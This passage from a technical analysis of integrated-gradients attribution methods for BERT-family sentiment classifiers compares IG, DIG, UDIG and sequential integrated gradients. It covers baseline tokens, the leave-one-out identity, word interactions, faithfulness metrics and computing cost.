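| DistilBERT | IG, [PAD] | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 |
| DistilBERT | UDIG, [MASK] | −1.653 | 0.389 | 0.165 |
| DistilBERT | DIG, [MASK] | −1.69 | 0.384 | 0.167 |
| DistilBERT | IG, [MASK] | −1.96 | 0.445 | 0.151 |
| BERT | IG, [PAD] | −0.670 | 0.237 | 0.396 |
| BERT | UDIG, [MASK] | −1.024 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
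| BERT | DIG, [MASK] | −0.777 | 0.287 | 0.345 |
| BERT | IG, [MASK] | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |

On DistilBERT, plain IG with [MASK] beats UDIG on all three metrics without any anchor search. On BERT, UDIG is slightly ahead on log-odds and sufficiency, while IG is ahead by a larger margin on comprehensiveness. IG with [MASK] beats UDIG on comprehensiveness in all six sentiment settings, on log-odds in five and on sufficiency in four.

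The IMDB results are harder to compare across papers because they come from different samples, about 650 reviews in one and 2,000 in the other, and neither paper gives margins of error. Comparisons on SST2 are more reliable because both papers follow the 2021 setup and their IG scores with [PAD] nearly agree. Enguehard reports log-odds of −0.954 on DistilBERT and −0.658 on BERT, while Sinha Roy and Kundu report −0.950 and −0.670.

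UDIG's small lead in log-odds on BERT may still come from the test itself. Gradient-times-input uses no baseline, so changing the baseline token shouldn't affect its results. In Enguehard's runs with BERT on SST2, the method's comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the same with either token, but its log-odds is −0.454 with [PAD] and −0.263 with [MASK]. The most likely explanation is that the log-odds test replaced the top-scored words with [PAD] in one set of runs and with [MASK] in the other.

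Sinha Roy and Kundu say they used the 2021 metrics, which replace words with [PAD]. If they did, UDIG's test on BERT was easier, because [PAD] lowers that model's probabilities more than [MASK] does. On DistilBERT and SST2, the log-odds of gradient-times-input changes only from −0.402 to −0.412, so IG's lead there is more reliable.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this problem, and they also allow UDIG and DIG to be compared with the same baseline. On each metric, UDIG is better in three of the six settings, DIG in two, and they tie in one. Searching from evenly spaced points therefore brings no consistent gain when both methods start from [MASK].

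A fair test would run all three methods with both tokens on the same sentences. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any other independent test of UDIG. Aghababaei and colleagues left even DIG out of their comparison because it is slow and hadn't consistently improved on IG with RoBERTa.

Their results for plain IG are also evidence against using [MASK] by default. [MASK] had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the four baselines, behind [PAD], a zero vector and the average embedding. The differences were small but statistically significant. Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend [MASK] for every model that has such a token, and a zero vector or [PAD] for models such as GPT that don't. They report no UDIG scores for either substitute.

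## How sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time

Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) keeps IG's straight line but moves only one word along it at a time, while the rest of the sentence stays as written. Enguehard proposed it in 2023 so that the model would always receive something close to the original sentence. He doesn't mention that this makes a word's score, before normalisation, equal to the change in the output when [MASK] replaces that word alone. The path from [MASK] to the word therefore has no effect on the score.

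### A separate baseline for each word

Halfway along IG's line, the embedding of "not" in "the film is not bad" is only halfway between the baseline and its real value, and the model may respond to "bad" as it would in "the film is bad". DIG also moves "not" while it measures the gradient for "bad". Enguehard argues that both methods can measure gradients on a sentence with a very different meaning from the original.

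SIG avoids this by giving each word its own baseline sentence. For the $i$-th word, the baseline is the original sentence with [MASK] in that one position:

$$\bar x^{\,i} = (x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, \text{[MASK]}, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n).$$

The baseline for "bad" is "the film is not [MASK]", and the baseline for "not" is "the film is [MASK] bad". Enguehard points out that these baselines resemble the partly masked sentences BERT was originally trained on.

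SIG then scores the words as follows:

1. It replaces the $i$-th word with [MASK] and leaves all the others in place.
2. It moves that one vector in a straight line from [MASK] back to the word and collects the gradients for it along the way.
3. It multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the word and [MASK].
4. It returns to the intact sentence and repeats the procedure for the next word.

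SIG gives each word its own path, rather than moving the words one after another along a single path as its name suggests. All these paths end at the same sentence. SIG reduces the number of blended vectors in the input from $n$ to one, but that vector is still a blend for most of its path and is no closer to a real word than in IG.

### From the formula to a word score

For the $j$-th number of the $i$-th word, Enguehard defines

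$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar x_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar x^{\,i} + \alpha(x - \bar x^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\bar x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number of the [MASK] embedding. The formula is IG's with $\bar x^{\,i}$ as the baseline. Since $x$ and $\bar x^{\,i}$ differ only in row $i$, the other rows stay constant for every $\alpha$. On a one-word text the two methods are identical. Enguehard observes that they tend to agree on short sentences and disagree more on longer ones.

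To get one score per word, SIG adds up the dimensions and then divides by the overall size of the attributions:

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x), \qquad \mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = \frac{S_i}{\lVert \mathrm{SIG} \rVert} .$$

Normalisation divides every word's attribution score in a sentence by the same positive number, so the words keep their order and the three faithfulness scores stay the same. But it removes information about the size of the attributions. If one two-word text has attribution scores of 0.40 and 0.20 and another has 0.04 and 0.02, dividing each pair by its Euclidean length turns both into 0.89 and 0.45.

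Enguehard's code in tint returns the values before summing and normalising. It uses 50 steps by default and Gauss–Legendre integration, which weights unevenly spaced points to estimate the integral more accurately than a plain Riemann sum. At each point, the code computes gradients for the whole sentence but keeps only those for the moving word.

Spectral Integrated Gradients is a different method with the same abbreviation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents it mainly as a method for images.

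### Why the score equals leave-one-out masking

The chain-rule argument for IG's completeness also applies to each of SIG's paths. On the path for the $i$-th word, only row $i$ changes, so the terms for all the other words are zero and that word's own dimensions account for the whole change in the output:

$$S_i = F(x) - F(\bar x^{\,i}) .$$

Enguehard presents this equation as a form of completeness that holds for each word separately. Its right-hand side, the output for the full sentence minus the output with one word masked, is also the definition of leave-one-out masking. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses this definition for models such as BERT. The idea is much older than SIG. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) compares deleting the word with replacing it with a token for unknown words, and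 cites work from 2008 as a source. It follows directly from Enguehard's equation that SIG's word scores are leave-one-out scores, although no paper appears to state this.

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for "the film is not bad" and 0.40 for "the film is not [MASK]". The SIG score of "bad" is then the difference, 0.40, regardless of the gradients between the two inputs. With a finite number of steps, SIG only estimates this value.

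By the gradient theorem, the same holds for any other path from [MASK] to the word. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier table of paths for $F = x_1x_2$ were two dimensions of one word's embedding, that word would score 1 on all three paths. The path changes only how much each dimension contributes, and the word's score is the sum of those contributions.

Combining SIG with DIG's path through real words therefore can't change the exact word scores. Enguehard implemented this combination and published its results with his code, but left it out of the paper. Any difference between its word scores and SIG's must come from numerical error, which is probably larger for the combination because DIG's steps can be long.

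The identity also gives SIG an advantage over IG. In the earlier example with a hidden term, $F = x_1 + x_2 + 12\,x_1(1-x_1)\,x_2$, IG's scores were −1 and 3, while SIG gives the correct values, $F(1,1) - F(0,1) = 1$ and $F(1,1) - F(1,0) = 1$. More generally, SIG's exact word scores depend only on the model's output for the original sentence and for $n$ copies with one [MASK] each, so two models that agree on every sequence of real tokens always get the same scores. For word scores, SIG therefore solves the problem that led Sanyal and Ren to search for real words, without needing a search.

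It is still unclear whether the output for a sentence containing [MASK] is meaningful. BERT saw such sentences in its original training, but a sentiment classifier normally learns its task from complete reviews. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* warns that masked inputs probably differ from the data a model was trained on, and recommends models that support masking. Another remedy is prediction difference analysis, which averages over many replacements for the missing word instead of using one fixed token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this keeps the inputs realistic but requires a second model to estimate which replacements are likely in context.

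### Words that work together

Per-word completeness doesn't make the scores of a whole sentence add up to the total change in the model's output. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ both rise from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,1)$. The first reaches 1 only when both words are present, while the second reaches 1 when either word is.

| Function | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ | SIG scores | IG scores |
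|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

SIG's total is too high for the first function and too low for the second, while IG can't tell the two functions apart.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, provide a general explanation. They split a model's output into the independent effect of each variable and the interaction effects of groups of variables. For two words, the interaction is

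$$J = F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first only}) - F(\text{second only}) + F(\text{neither}) .$$

They prove that erasing one variable at a time gives each variable its independent effect plus the full value of every interaction it takes part in. IG instead divides each interaction among its variables in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1x_2$, the independent effects are 0 and the interaction is 1, so SIG gives each variable 1 and IG gives each 1/2. For $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, the independent effects are 1 each and the interaction is −1, so SIG gives each variable $1 - 1 = 0$ and IG gives each $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$.

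Deng and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a study room with the function $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$. When all three objects are present, the output is 5. Erasing them one at a time gives the book a score of 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, a total of 9. IG gives the book 3.67 and the others 0.67 each, which adds up to 5. Deng and colleagues require the shares of an interaction to add up to the interaction. IG meets this requirement, but one-at-a-time erasure does not, and so neither does SIG.

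Counting an interaction several times is a mistake if the scores are meant to divide the output among the words. But if each score is meant to show what would happen without that word, then 1 and 1 are correct for $x_1x_2$, because removing either word reduces the output to 0.

The phrase "not bad" shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the classifier returns these probabilities of "positive".

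| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| the film is not bad | 0.80 |
| the film is [MASK] bad | 0.10 |
| the film is not [MASK] | 0.40 |
| the film is [MASK] [MASK] | 0.50 |

SIG gives "not" a score of 0.70 and "bad" a score of 0.40. These scores add up to 1.10, although the two words together raise the probability by only 0.30. "Bad" gets a positive score because SIG measures its effect only when "not" is present. On its own, "bad" lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.10.

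The Shapley–Shubik score averages a word's effect over all orders. "Bad" has an effect of −0.40 when it comes first and +0.40 when it comes last, so its score is 0. "Not" has effects of −0.10 and 0.70, so its score is 0.30. SIG uses only the effect each word has when it comes last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this kind of erasure as a Shapley estimate based on a single combination of the other features.

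### What SIG's Delta measures

The result of Deng and colleagues also gives a formula for the gap in SIG's total. An interaction among $k$ words enters the sum $k$ times instead of once. If $J(S)$ is the interaction among a group of words $S$, and $\bar x$ is the sentence with every word masked, then

$$\sum_{i} S_i - \big(F(x) - F(\bar x)\big) = \sum_{|S| \ge 2} (|S| - 1)\, J(S) .$$

In the study-room example, three objects share an interaction of 2, so the gap is $2 \times 2 = 4$, the difference between 9 and 5. The left-hand side is Delta for SIG's exact scores. Unlike IG's Delta, it reflects how strongly the words interact, so taking more steps doesn't reduce it.

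Enguehard's measurements for BERT on SST2 fit this account.

| Method | Steps | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | 0.304 |
| IG | 250 | 0.055 |
| SIG | 10 | 4.93 |
| SIG | 50 | 4.82 |

Using five times as many steps cut IG's Delta by more than 80% but SIG's by only 2%. A gap of 4.82 suggests that Enguehard explained the model's raw class score. If the explained output were a probability, no word could score more than 1, so a gap that large would require many words in a typical sentence to each change the prediction substantially on their own.

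The SIG function in tint can return this same Delta as the approximation error, but raising the number of steps will not make it small. A valid check compares each $S_i$ with $F(x) - F(\bar x^{\,i})$, which is already the exact score, so anyone who computes it no longer needs the estimate.

### Words that overlap

SIG's zero scores for $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ correspond to a review such as "a brilliant and wonderful film". If the classifier is certain with either "brilliant" or "wonderful" alone, masking one of them doesn't change the output, so both score zero. Enguehard lists this as a desirable property called sensitivity, which requires a word to score zero if masking it leaves the output the same. This makes sense for a single unimportant word, but when two words can substitute for each other, it gives the false impression that the model used neither.

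This can also change the ranking. Take a third word with a small effect of its own, so that

$$F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.1\,x_3 .$$

SIG gives the three words scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, so it ranks the third word first. IG gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Removing only the third word lowers the output more than removing only one of the others. But removing IG's top two words lowers the output from 1.1 to 0.1, while removing SIG's top word and one of the other two lowers it only to 1.0.

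A confident classifier can also make SIG's scores very small even when the words aren't redundant. Suppose a review has four words of praise, each of which adds 2 to the model's internal score, and a sigmoid turns that score into a probability. With all four words, the internal score is 8 and the probability is 0.9997. With one word masked, they are 6 and 0.9975. Each word therefore gets a SIG score of about 0.002, compared with 0.125 from IG. This is the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve, and it returns in SIG because the other three words stay in place. It matters less for the ranking, because a word that adds more to the internal score still gets a higher SIG score. Explaining the internal score instead of the probability avoids the problem and gives each word a score of 2.

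Overlap also occurs within words, because SIG masks one token at a time and some tokens are only fragments of words. In "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest", one of Enguehard's examples, IG's top-scored tokens include the fragment "gr" and SIG's include "ea". When one fragment is masked, the model still receives the rest of the word, so its output may change little. Adding up the fragments' scores doesn't solve this, since they may all be close to zero. Scoring the whole word would require masking all its fragments together.

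Researchers who study the inner workings of language models face the same difficulty. In activation patching, they replace the activity of one internal component and measure how the output changes. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect also includes interactions with other components. They studied a group of components that GPT-2 uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. Components whose importance depended on the state of others appeared to have either no effect or too large an effect. Ranking components one by one can therefore miss mechanisms that appear only when several are changed together, and ranking words by SIG has the same limitation.

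### Interchangeable words get equal scores

Enguehard's counterexample doesn't support his claim that SIG fails to preserve symmetry between words. He considers a model with two interchangeable words, so that $F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1)$, and a text in which both words are $a$. A symmetric method should give them equal scores. He argues that SIG does so only if $a$ is itself [MASK], because the two words otherwise have different baselines, ([MASK], $a$) and ($a$, [MASK]).

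The two scores are

$$S_1 = F(a, a) - F(\text{[MASK]}, a), \qquad S_2 = F(a, a) - F(a, \text{[MASK]}) .$$

The model is symmetric, so it returns the same output for both baselines, $F(\text{[MASK]}, a) = F(a, \text{[MASK]})$, even though they are different sentences. The scores are therefore equal for any word $a$. The individual dimensions also get equal scores, because the two paths mirror each other and the gradients along them match.

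*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that erasing one feature at a time treats all features alike if every feature has the same replacement value. SIG meets this condition because it uses the same [MASK] embedding for every word.

The correction matters more for theory than for practice. BERT uses the position of each word, so swapping two words usually changes its output and the symmetry axiom rarely applies. But the correction shows how SIG differs from the Shapley value, which is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness and a rule for features that don't interact with others. Before normalisation, SIG's word scores satisfy all of these except completeness for the whole sentence.

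### What SIG costs

SIG computes a full set of gradients for every word, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the text. Aghababaei and colleagues list this extra computation and the loss of completeness as SIG's two drawbacks compared with IG. Leave-one-out masking needs one forward pass for the full text and one for each masked word. A gradient evaluation takes more computation than a forward pass because it also requires a backward pass.

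| Method | Text of 25 words | Text of 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| IG, 50 steps | 50 gradient evaluations | 50 gradient evaluations |
| SIG, 50 steps | 1,250 gradient evaluations | 12,500 gradient evaluations |
| SIG, 10 steps | 250 gradient evaluations | 2,500 gradient evaluations |
| Leave-one-out masking | 26 forward passes | 251 forward passes |

Each evaluation also takes longer on a longer text, so the total time grows faster than the number of words. On a single Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics card, Enguehard needed about an hour per model for SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes. For 2,000 IMDB reviews, SIG took about two days with DistilBERT and about five days with BERT or RoBERTa, which is more than three and a half minutes per review.

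If one gradient evaluation takes as much compute as two or three forward passes, 50 evaluations take as much as 100 to 150 passes. On that assumption, leave-one-out masking would have scored the same 2,000 reviews with BERT in about an hour, with no approximation error.

Enguehard recommends using fewer steps for long texts. On SST2 with BERT, SIG with 10 steps takes about as long as IG with 250 and still has better log-odds. Going from 50 steps to 10 worsens SIG's log-odds from −1.19 to −1.14 and its comprehensiveness from 0.392 to 0.373. The exact scores don't depend on the number of steps, so these losses come from numerical error. Leave-one-out masking would avoid that error with less computation than SIG needs at either 10 or 50 steps.

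Using gradients to estimate such effects makes sense when it saves computation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses them to estimate how a language model's output would change if one of its internal features were set to zero. Computing this change exactly would take a separate forward pass for every feature, while averaging gradients at 10 intermediate values takes the same number of passes however many features there are. SIG lacks this advantage because it starts a new path for every word.

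SIG gives each embedding dimension a separate score, which leave-one-out masking can't do. These scores could be useful for studying the embeddings themselves, but the usual word score adds them up. Enguehard's experiments compare SIG with five gradient-based methods, but not with leave-one-out masking.

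## How the methods compare when the baseline token changes

Enguehard compared IG, DIG and SIG in nine settings (three models on three datasets), once with [PAD] as the baseline token and once with [MASK]. With [PAD], DIG beat IG in most settings and SIG beat both by a wide margin. With [MASK], IG improved enough to overtake DIG and come close to SIG.

### Results with [PAD] and [MASK]

The experiment used the same models, datasets, scores and 20% cut-off as the 2021 tests of DIG. IG and SIG used 50 interpolation steps, while DIG used the Greedy rule with 30 points. The table gives the results on SST2. The first number in each cell is for [PAD] and the second for [MASK].

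| Model | Method | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IG | −0.954 / −1.96 | 0.251 / 0.445 | 0.273 / 0.151 |
| DistilBERT | DIG | −1.222 / −1.69 | 0.310 / 0.384 | 0.237 / 0.167 |
| DistilBERT | SIG | −1.993 / −2.02 | 0.466 / 0.473 | 0.108 / 0.099 |
| RoBERTa | IG | −0.726 / −1.44 | 0.227 / 0.405 | 0.315 / 0.226 |
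| RoBERTa | DIG | −0.812 / −0.824 | 0.249 / 0.263 | 0.287 / 0.278 |
| RoBERTa | SIG | −1.346 / −1.62 | 0.398 / 0.440 | 0.244 / 0.216 |
| BERT | IG | −0.658 / −0.981 | 0.235 / 0.345 | 0.398 / 0.352 |
| BERT | DIG | −0.879 / −0.777 | 0.292 / 0.287 | 0.374 / 0.345 |
| BERT | SIG | −1.30 / −1.19 | 0.393 / 0.392 | 0.331 / 0.312 |

On DistilBERT, replacing the words that IG ranks highest typically left the predicted class with 39% of its original probability in the [PAD] run and 14% in the [MASK] run. For DIG, the figure fell from 29% to 18%. For SIG, it was 14% with [PAD] and barely changed with [MASK].

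IG also overtook DIG on the other two datasets. These are the comprehensiveness scores, again with [PAD] first.

| Model and dataset | IG | DIG | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.186 / 0.534 | 0.297 / 0.304 | 0.585 / 0.564 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.169 / 0.441 | 0.187 / 0.186 | 0.291 / 0.404 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.117 / 0.302 | 0.192 / 0.207 | 0.352 / 0.364 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 / 0.341 | 0.257 / 0.273 | 0.378 / 0.331 |
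| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.151 / 0.354 | 0.153 / 0.223 | 0.318 / 0.361 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.201 / 0.307 | 0.267 / 0.293 | 0.360 / 0.390 |

The next table counts the settings, out of nine, in which DIG or SIG did better than IG.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIG better than IG, [PAD] | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| DIG better than IG, [MASK] | 0 | 0 | 1 |
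| SIG better than IG, [PAD] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| SIG better than IG, [MASK] | 8 | 7 | 8 |

With [MASK] as the baseline, IG beat SIG on comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB and for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes. IG also had slightly better log-odds for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes (−0.540 against −0.533). It beat SIG on sufficiency only for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes (0.242 against 0.251).

With [MASK] as the baseline, SIG's sufficiency on IMDB was close to perfect, at 0.004 for DistilBERT and practically zero for RoBERTa. Keeping only the top 20% of words left the average probability almost unchanged. This is easier on IMDB than on SST2 because 20% of a 250-word review is 50 words, compared with five for an average SST2 sentence.

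### The log-odds test seems to have changed too

Comparing the two runs assumes that only the attribution methods' baseline changed. Gradient-times-input uses no baseline, so its log-odds should be the same in both runs if this assumption holds. But they changed in all nine settings, including BERT on SST2 (described in the section on UDIG), often by a large factor.

| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
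|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | −0.402 / −0.412 | −0.318 / −0.199 | −0.454 / −0.263 |
| IMDB | −0.189 / −0.153 | −0.216 / −0.089 | −0.654 / −0.291 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | −0.152 / −0.257 | −0.211 / −0.121 | −0.806 / −0.438 |

The method's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores hardly changed between the two runs. On SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, they match to within rounding in five of the six settings, which confirms that the method selected the same words in both runs. This supports the explanation that the log-odds test replaced words with [PAD] in one run and [MASK] in the other.

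RoBERTa on SST2 is the exception, where gradient-times-input's comprehensiveness fell from 0.085 to 0.076 and its sufficiency rose from 0.398 to 0.426. Something besides the token must have differed between those runs. On IMDB, the small changes (up to 0.005 in comprehensiveness and 0.015 in sufficiency) probably come from different random samples of reviews. They give a rough idea of how much chance affects the results, which is useful because Enguehard reports no margins of error.

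The documentation of the released code is compatible with this explanation but doesn't prove it. In time_interpret (tint), users of the comprehensiveness metric can choose the value that replaces removed features (zero by default), so the metric can overwrite words instead of deleting them. But if Enguehard had overwritten them with the baseline token for comprehensiveness, the scores of gradient-times-input would probably have changed there as well. His [PAD] results for DIG also match several of the 2021 results digit for digit, so he probably used the original definition, which deletes words.

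Log-odds is therefore a poor guide to how [MASK] affects a method. For BERT on SST2, DIG's log-odds worsened from −0.879 to −0.777 with [MASK], but its comprehensiveness was almost the same and its sufficiency improved. Replacing words with [MASK] seems to disturb BERT less than replacing them with [PAD]. For the same reason, log-odds understates how much IG gained on BERT. The effect is reversed for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, where [MASK] lowered the probability more than [PAD] did, even for gradient-times-input.

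Log-odds can still rank the methods within a single run, because it tests them all in the same way. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are more reliable for comparing results between runs.

### Most of IG's deficit came from [PAD]

Averaging those two scores over the nine settings shows which methods depend on the token.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, [PAD] | Comprehensiveness, [MASK] | Sufficiency, [PAD] | Sufficiency, [MASK] |
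|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.350 | 0.351 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.440 | 0.330 |
| GradShap | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.278 |
| IG | 0.194 | 0.386 | 0.278 | 0.205 |
| DIG | 0.245 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.238 |
| SIG | 0.393 | 0.413 | 0.181 | 0.165 |

IG's average comprehensiveness doubled when [MASK] replaced [PAD], while DIG's rose by only a tenth. DIG therefore lost its lead mainly because IG improved. Enguehard doesn't explain why DIG gained so little.

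The SIG paper describes the method as robust to the choice of baseline token, and the average scores support this. One likely reason is that IG starts from a sentence in which every word is the baseline token, whereas SIG replaces only one word at a time and keeps the rest, so an unsuitable token does less harm. Some individual scores still changed a lot. With [MASK] as the baseline, RoBERTa's comprehensiveness on IMDB rose from 0.291 to 0.404, while DistilBERT's on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 0.378 to 0.331.

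SIG's lead over IG in average comprehensiveness fell from about 0.20 to 0.03, and its lead in sufficiency fell from about 0.10 to 0.04. IG made up most of the difference even though it moved all the words together in both runs, so moving them together can't by itself explain IG's poor results with [PAD].

### Real words or intact sentences

Enguehard infers from IG's better results with [MASK] that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren believed. He also infers from SIG's better results that keeping the interpolated sentences close in meaning to the original is key to a good explanation.

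There is fairly good evidence that interpolation points don't have to be near real words. If they did, DIG should keep at least some of its advantage over IG when the baseline is [MASK], but it lost to IG in 26 of 27 comparisons. The 2021 finding that random anchors work almost as well as DIG's search also fits this conclusion.

DIG's uneven steps and the different rates at which its words move along their paths could also account for its losses. Enguehard reports Delta for IG and SIG but not for DIG, so it is unclear how much of DIG's loss comes from a poor approximation of the integral. He also doesn't measure how far the paths to [MASK] are from real words. His results are therefore stronger evidence against DIG than against the idea that paths should stay close to real words.

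The second inference has a more basic problem. SIG's exact word scores are leave-one-out scores, which don't depend on the interpolated sentences, so preserving the meaning of those sentences can't be what makes SIG better. It can matter, however, that the sentence with the masked word keeps all the other words.

A weaker version of Enguehard's explanation could still be right for IG, because the interpolated sentences do affect IG's word scores. A sentence halfway to [MASK] may preserve more of the original meaning than one halfway to [PAD], and Enguehard expects [MASK] to give better interpolations because models encounter it in training. But his experiment doesn't measure how much meaning the interpolated sentences preserve or how good the gradients are at those points.

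SIG's different treatment of interactions could also explain its lead. The Shapley–Shubik method would help separate these explanations because it uses only complete tokens, as leave-one-out masking does, but measures each word in partly masked sentences. If it did as well as SIG, an intact context would not be necessary to match SIG's results.

### The same computing time

Because SIG needs more computation than IG, Enguehard also tested whether IG could match SIG's performance by using more steps. He ran this test with BERT on SST2, using the [MASK] baseline.

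| Method | Steps | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| IG | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 |
| IG | 10 × number of words | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| SIG | 10 per word | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
| SIG | 50 per word | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

The fairest comparison is between IG with 10 × $N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of words, and SIG with 10 steps per word. Both methods then use the same number of gradient evaluations, such as 120 for a 12-word sentence. SIG is better on all three scores.

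The extra steps barely improved IG's scores, which were already close to their limit on these tests at 50 steps, although its Delta continued to fall. SIG's advantage here therefore comes from what it calculates, not from the amount of computation. Enguehard ran this test on only one model and one dataset, and with [MASK] the gap between SIG and IG was wider on BERT than on the other two models.

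### Why erasure tests favour SIG

The faithfulness tests remove high-scoring words and measure the drop in probability. This is nearly what SIG measures, since it scores a word by how much the output drops when [MASK] replaces it.

For a five-word sentence, the top 20% is a single word. Suppose the model's output is the probability of the predicted class and the log-odds test replaces words with [MASK]. If $S_i$ is the exact SIG score of the $i$-th word before normalisation, the log-odds after replacing that word is

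$$\log \frac{p(\hat y \mid \bar x^{\,i})}{p(\hat y \mid x)} = \log\left(1 - \frac{S_i}{p(\hat y \mid x)}\right).$$

The larger $S_i$ is, the lower the log-odds, so by definition no other method can beat SIG's first choice on this test. The same is true when the test replaces several words whose effects are additive, because the total drop is then the sum of their SIG scores.

The advantage is no longer guaranteed when the words interact. Consider a model with three words and the output

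$$F = x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3 .$$

With all three words present, the output is 1.6. The first two matter only together, like "not" and "bad" in "not bad".

| Method | Scores of the three words | Top two words | Drop after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 1, 1, 0.6 | First and second | 1.0 |
| IG | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | Third and either of the others | 1.6 |

Removing the first word destroys the combination, so removing the second has no further effect. SIG correctly predicts the effect of removing each word alone, but IG selects the better pair. SIG can also miss words that can replace each other, such as "brilliant" and "wonderful" in the earlier example.

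Deleting a word also differs from masking it. In "the film is not [MASK]", the model can still infer that an adjective is missing, but deleting "bad" leaves "the film is not", which has no gap. SIG uses the masked sentence to score "bad", while comprehensiveness uses the shortened one. A word can therefore have a large SIG score but little effect when deleted, or the reverse.

Of the tests, sufficiency resembles SIG least, because it measures how well the top words support the prediction without the rest of the sentence. SIG still beat IG on sufficiency in eight of the nine settings with [MASK], so its good results are unlikely to come only from its similarity to the tests. But sufficiency isn't fully independent evidence, since words that matter in the complete sentence often matter on their own.

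In Enguehard's results, SIG's baseline token and the log-odds test's replacement token appear to change together, so their effects can't be separated. A simple experiment could measure how much SIG gains when the two tokens match. It would compute SIG's scores once with [PAD] as the baseline and once with [MASK], then test both sets of scores with each replacement token.

### A test on a model that rates agency

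Aghababaei and colleagues independently compared IG and SIG, with less favourable results for SIG. They needed an attribution method for BERTAgent, the RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, and also tested DeepLIFT and GradShap. They left out DIG because it is computationally demanding and gives inconsistent results with RoBERTa.

They used four sets of texts, chosen to cover a wide range of lengths.

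| Texts | Number | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Covid-19 | 1,600 | 25–64 |
| Sentences from IMDB reviews | 1,500 | 1–49 |
| Sentences from accounts of verbal aggression | 1,335 | 5–40 |
| Very short tweets ("snippets") | 300 | 2–14 |

DeepLIFT and GradShap had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four sets. SIG beat IG only on comprehensiveness for the snippets. When Aghababaei and colleagues grouped all the texts by length, SIG again beat IG only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about 10 tokens.

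The article presents these scores only as curves, without numbers for the differences between methods, which leaves some room for interpretation. Aghababaei's master's thesis, which expands on the article, describes SIG as having the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency across the datasets, with IG close behind. Both conclude that SIG's advantage is clearest for very short texts and doesn't justify the extra computation.

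On the snippets, the average running times per text were as follows.

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| SIG | 4.655 |
| IG | 0.454 |
| GradShap | 0.047 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |

SIG took about ten times as long as IG, which is roughly what we would expect for texts this short, since SIG uses a separate path for each token. Aghababaei and colleagues write that the results are equivalent on the other datasets, but SIG should become slower relative to IG as texts get longer.

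Several differences in the setup could explain why SIG did worse here than in Enguehard's tests. Aghababaei and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline for both methods. They also gave IG 300 steps on every dataset but SIG only 50 on the three datasets with longer texts. The lower step count probably matters little, since Enguehard also used 50 steps for SIG.

Aghababaei and colleagues also ranked words differently, by the absolute value of their scores, because BERTAgent's output can be positive or negative. Suppose removing one word lowers the output by 0.4 and removing another raises it by 0.3. Both words rank high, but if their effects add up, removing them together lowers the output by only 0.1. Accurate scores for single words can therefore give poor comprehensiveness on this test, which weakens SIG's built-in advantage.

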